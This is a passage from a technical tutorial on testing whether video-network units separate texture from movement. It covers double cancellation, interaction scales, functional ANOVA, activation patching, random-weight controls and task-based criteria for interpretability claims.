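Suppose some rescaling turned every cell into a sum of one number for the texture and one for the speed. The table has 3 for medium stripes and 2 for slow spots, so stripes + medium > spots + slow. It has 8 for fast spots and 7 for medium rings, so spots + fast > rings + medium. Adding these inequalities and cancelling the shared terms gives stripes + fast > rings + slow. But the table has 4 for fast stripes and 5 for slow rings, so no such rescaling exists. The requirement that the first two inequalities imply the third is called *double cancellation*, and testing it takes at least three textures and three speeds.

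The choice of scale often matters in genetics. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) studied about 300,000 people and found that a genetic score for height had significantly different effects in men and women (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹), but not on a logarithmic scale (p = 0.09). A likely reason is that a gene variant that makes everyone 1% taller adds more centimetres to men, who are taller on average. Across 32 traits, 46% of the significant interactions between genetic scores and sex disappeared under at least one power or logarithmic transformation. Those for testosterone mostly remained, which makes sense because its biology differs between the sexes.

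A unit's output function can create an interaction between parts whose contributions add in the unit's sum. Suppose stripes contribute 4 to the sum and spots 1, while leftward movement contributes 1 and rightward movement −2. For stripes, the sum is 5 with leftward movement and 2 with rightward movement. For spots, it is 2 and −1. After the network replaces the negative sum with zero, leftward movement gives an output 3 higher than rightward movement for stripes, but 2 higher for spots. *Discourse on measurement* describes the same problem in psychology, where conditions can have additive effects on the strength of a memory but interact in how they affect the frequency of recall. Psychologists can't observe the strength of a memory directly, but an analyst can read a unit's sums before the output function and build the grid from them.

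Using these sums also avoids missing a reversal. If the sums are −1 and −3 for stripes, and −3 and −1 for spots, the preference reverses, but the activations don't show it because all four are zero.

For experiments that combine two drugs, *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends reporting results on at least two scales if the right scale is uncertain. It also warns that a 3 × 3 grid may be too small to detect an interaction. Networks return exact activations, so measurement noise is less of a problem, but three textures are still a small sample of possible textures.

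### How main effects and interactions trade places

The effect of a part on its own is its *main effect*. Statistical software often measures main effects from a reference combination. For Unit B, let the reference be spots moving right, which give an activation of 10. Changing to stripes lowers the activation by 6, and so does changing to leftward movement. Making both changes gives 10 again, so the interaction is +12. The main effects depend on the choice of reference. These ones suggest that stripes and leftward movement both generally lower the activation, but leftward movement raises it by 6 when the reference is stripes moving right.

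In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) show that such descriptions can look contradictory and still give identical outputs. In one example, the interaction looks like AND in one description and OR in another, but the main effects also differ, which keeps the outputs the same. The choice of description is a convention, like those Posfai and colleagues study in models of DNA and proteins.

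Lengerich and colleagues solve the problem by counting as interaction only what the main effects can't explain. Their procedure moves the average of each row and column of the interaction table into the main effects, and repeats this until all these averages are zero. Unit A's activations then have the following parts:

- an overall average of 6
- +3 for stripes and −3 for spots
- +2 for left and −2 for right
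- an interaction of +1 for stripes moving left and spots moving right, and −1 for the other two combinations

For example, stripes moving left give 6 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 12. Unit B has an average of 7, no main effects and an interaction of +3 or −3.

These results hold if all four combinations are equally common. If 80% of the videos in each direction show stripes, Unit B's average activation is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 for leftward movement and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 for rightward movement. The unit now seems to prefer leftward movement, although its four activations haven't changed. Lengerich and colleagues therefore say that effects are meaningful only for a stated distribution of data. An analyst should publish the whole grid with any main effects and state the weight given to each texture and movement.

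### Moving displacement fields to another template

The result of swapping parts between units depends on how each split fixed its template. If a unit's displacement fields give the positions ψ_t, another split of the same video has the positions φ ∘ ψ_t and a template rearranged to compensate for φ. A template J borrowed from another unit doesn't compensate for φ, so the first split gives the frames J ∘ ψ_t and the second gives J ∘ φ ∘ ψ_t.

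If φ mirrors the template, the first split shows the borrowed texture the right way round and the second shows its mirror image. The pattern moves the same way in both videos, but a unit that responds to diagonal stripes in one orientation may respond to only one of the videos.

One solution is to make every template equal to the first frame by using the positions ψ₁⁻¹ ∘ ψ_t, in which φ cancels. This requires displacement fields that don't fold. The result still depends on which frame is the reference. If the original pattern doubles in size between the first and eighth frames, a borrowed texture grows from normal to double size when the first frame is the reference, but from half to normal size when the eighth is. The analyst should therefore build the grid once with each reference frame and keep only the conclusions that agree.

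Swapping can also expose hidden errors. Vertical offsets have no effect in a video of vertical stripes, so they can take almost any value that the starting noise and the penalties allow. If the analyst applies the same fields to a template of spots, the spots jump up and down. A weak response to the new video might then be due to movements that were never in the original. Swapping fields from several equally good fits would show how much the grid depends on these accidental values.

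Boundaries between patches cause a similar problem. A motion field whose patches move in opposite directions may fit the gaps in one texture but tear another. Including some uniform motions in the grid would help separate the effect of tearing from the effect of direction.

### Changing the signal inside the network

A network can contain a signal that does not affect the unit being studied. *What, Where, and How* (2026) trained linear probes to detect camera movements from the features of video networks. For movements such as panning, the area under the ROC curve exceeded 0.95, so the probe ranked a clip with the movement above a clip without it more than 95% of the time. The features therefore contain information about these movements, but only an intervention can show whether a unit uses it.

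An analyst could test this for Unit A in four steps:

1. Show the network many textures moving left and right. In a layer before the unit, subtract the average activations for right from those for left to find a candidate direction signal.
2. Record the layer's activations for stripes moving right and for spots moving left.
3. Run the network on stripes moving right, but replace the value of the direction signal with its value for spots moving left. Leave the rest of the layer unchanged.
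4. Compare Unit A's activation with the grid.

If the unit uses the direction signal and that signal carries only direction, the activation should rise from 6 to 12, the value for stripes moving left. If it stays at 6, the unit doesn't depend on this signal, or another signal makes up for the change. If it falls towards 4, the value for spots moving left, the signal probably carries texture as well. Random changes of the same size should have much less effect. The test should also use textures that weren't in the first step, since a signal that works only for familiar textures isn't a general signal for direction.

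Joseph and colleagues changed direction signals in V-JEPA 2, but they measured the result with a separate probe. Measuring a later unit's activation would test more directly whether the network uses those signals.

Replacing a signal can reveal more than removing it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1. Switching off one component has no effect because the other still works, so from these tests alone, the explanation could be A, B or both. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, so the explanation must include A. The same test on B shows that it must also include B. In a large network, however, analysts rarely know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

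### Networks with a known mechanism

An analyst can check the whole procedure on a network whose workings are known. Geirhos and colleagues did this for preferred images by connecting two existing units of an image network to four new ones. One of the new units responds to feathers in photographs, but its preferred image shows a doughnut. Another distinguishes photographs from optimised images and sends them along different paths. Altering every unit in the last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

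The same problem may occur in an unmodified network. Geirhos and colleagues compared how photographs and preferred images of the same category activate each layer of such a network. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for the two kinds of image differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated categories. An analyst could run this check on videos by comparing the layer activations for the preferred video with those for real clips that strongly excite the same unit.

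To test a split, one could build two small networks. In the first, one branch recognises a texture in single frames, another detects a direction of movement in any texture, and the final unit adds their outputs. The second contains a motion energy unit, which adds the squares of two slanted filters and has no separate parts for texture and displacement. Li and Li's fit always produces a template and displacement fields, so getting them for both networks would not distinguish the two. If the later tests also fail to distinguish them, the results of those tests on I3D or C3D would not be evidence that the parts are separate.

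The motion energy unit also shows that the result can depend on how the analyst measures movement. Suppose the unit responds best when each pixel completes a cycle of light and dark every 8 frames, whatever the width of the stripes. The cycles have the following lengths:

| Distance between stripes | 1 pixel per frame | 2 pixels per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 8 frames | 4 frames |
| 16 pixels | 16 frames | 8 frames |

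The unit prefers the slower speed for narrow stripes and the faster speed for wide ones. This reversal would disappear if the columns showed the length of the cycle instead of the speed in pixels. A reversal therefore rules out separate preferences for the parts as the analyst has defined them, but the unit might still have separate preferences for parts defined another way.

The networks that Ras and colleagues trained allow a more realistic test, because explicit numbers describe the movement in each kernel. For first-layer kernels, an analyst could compare these numbers directly with the fitted displacement fields.

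### Networks with random weights

If a method gives the same kind of result for a network that has learned nothing, the result isn't evidence of learning. *SUNY* (2023) checks for this problem in saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter for a network's decision. It replaces the weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the top, and makes a new map after each step. A method fails if the maps hardly change.

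Randomising I3D's weights will almost certainly change the details of the preferred videos, because the search depends on the weights, so the test should check whether the general finding remains. If kernels in randomly initialised copies of I3D also seem to prefer interleaved patches that jitter, the pattern could come from the architecture, the search or the fit, and would be weak evidence of what I3D learned from human actions.

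*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain areas whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had made so many comparisons that some looked significant by chance.

The paper reports a similar problem with BERT, a language model. At every layer, probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 models with random weights. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random models only in the middle layers. The layers that failed this comparison may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the representations of individual words and remains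 after layers with random weights process them.

To calculate a p-value, the analyst repeats the whole procedure on B random networks:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If two of them match the real network, p is 3/21, or about 0.14. If an analyst tests 100 kernels, the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons requires p to be at most 0.05/100 = 0.0005 for each kernel. The lowest possible p-value with B random networks is 1/(B + 1), so the analyst needs at least 1,999 of them. Testing one summary for the whole network, such as the share of kernels with separate preferences, would require far fewer random networks.

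The paper recommends other controls because beating a fully random network is weak evidence. A partly trained network can show when a finding appears during training, and randomising one block of layers can show where it comes from. Another control rotates a layer's activations, which mixes the units but preserves all the information. If a finding about individual units is just as strong after the rotation, it isn't specific to those units.

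### Stating the claim as a task

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an explanation as a simpler model that answers chosen questions about a network. An analyst specifies three things in advance, which together make up the *task*:

- the queries, meaning the questions the explanation should answer and how much each one counts
- the admissible explanations
- the measure of error

For a split into texture and movement, the queries could be "What is the unit's activation for this texture with this movement?" for every pairing of the two. An admissible explanation could be a set of numbers, one per texture and one per movement, with each activation predicted by multiplying the two numbers for its pairing. The error could be the average squared difference between the predicted and real activations. The task is identifiable if only one admissible explanation has the lowest error,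 apart from changes that leave the predictions the same, such as doubling all the texture numbers and halving all the movement numbers.

The original test measures how well the parts rebuild the video. It queries only pixel colours, so it does not test whether the network uses the parts.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretation can fail:

| Failure | Example for a split |
|---|---|
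| Estimation error | Another starting point or set of textures gives a different result |
| Misspecification | Even the best product predicts the grid badly, as for Unit B |
| Non-identifiability | Several different splits answer every query equally well |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The analyst measures how well a template rebuilds a video, but claims that the kernel prefers that texture |

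More random starts help with the first problem but not with the third, non-identifiability. For that, the paper recommends richer queries or a narrower set of explanations. If an exact explanation exists, adding queries can reduce the number of exact explanations but never increase it. If several remain, the analyst should report all of them as a group.

The paper exempts exploratory work from these requirements because such work is meant to suggest hypotheses. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using preferred images to explore a network but not to confirm how it works. Li and Li's displacement fields could therefore be a reasonable starting point for an experiment, even before anyone knows whether the kernel uses them.

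### What each result allows an analyst to claim

The claims in the table apply to the textures and movements that the analyst tested.

| Result | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| The rebuilt video loses most of the response, but equally large random noise doesn't | The split leaves out something the unit needs |
| The rebuilt video keeps the response | The split preserves what excites the unit in this video, but the unit may not use the parts separately |
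| A repeated frame keeps most of the response | The unit doesn't need actual movement, though it may respond to signs of movement in a still image |
| The response changes when the frames run backwards | The order of the frames matters to the unit |
| A product or sum predicts combinations left out of the fit | The unit's responses fit separate preferences for texture and movement |
| The parts interact, but an increasing rescaling removes the interaction | Separate preferences are possible on the new scale, which the analyst should name |
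| The preferred movement reverses between textures | The unit prefers combinations of the parts as defined |
| Replacing an internal motion signal has the predicted effect with new textures, and random changes don't | The unit uses that signal for movement |
| The procedure gives the same result for a network with separate parts and one without them | The procedure can't support a claim that the parts are separate |
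| Networks with random weights give equally strong results | The finding is not evidence of what the network learned |
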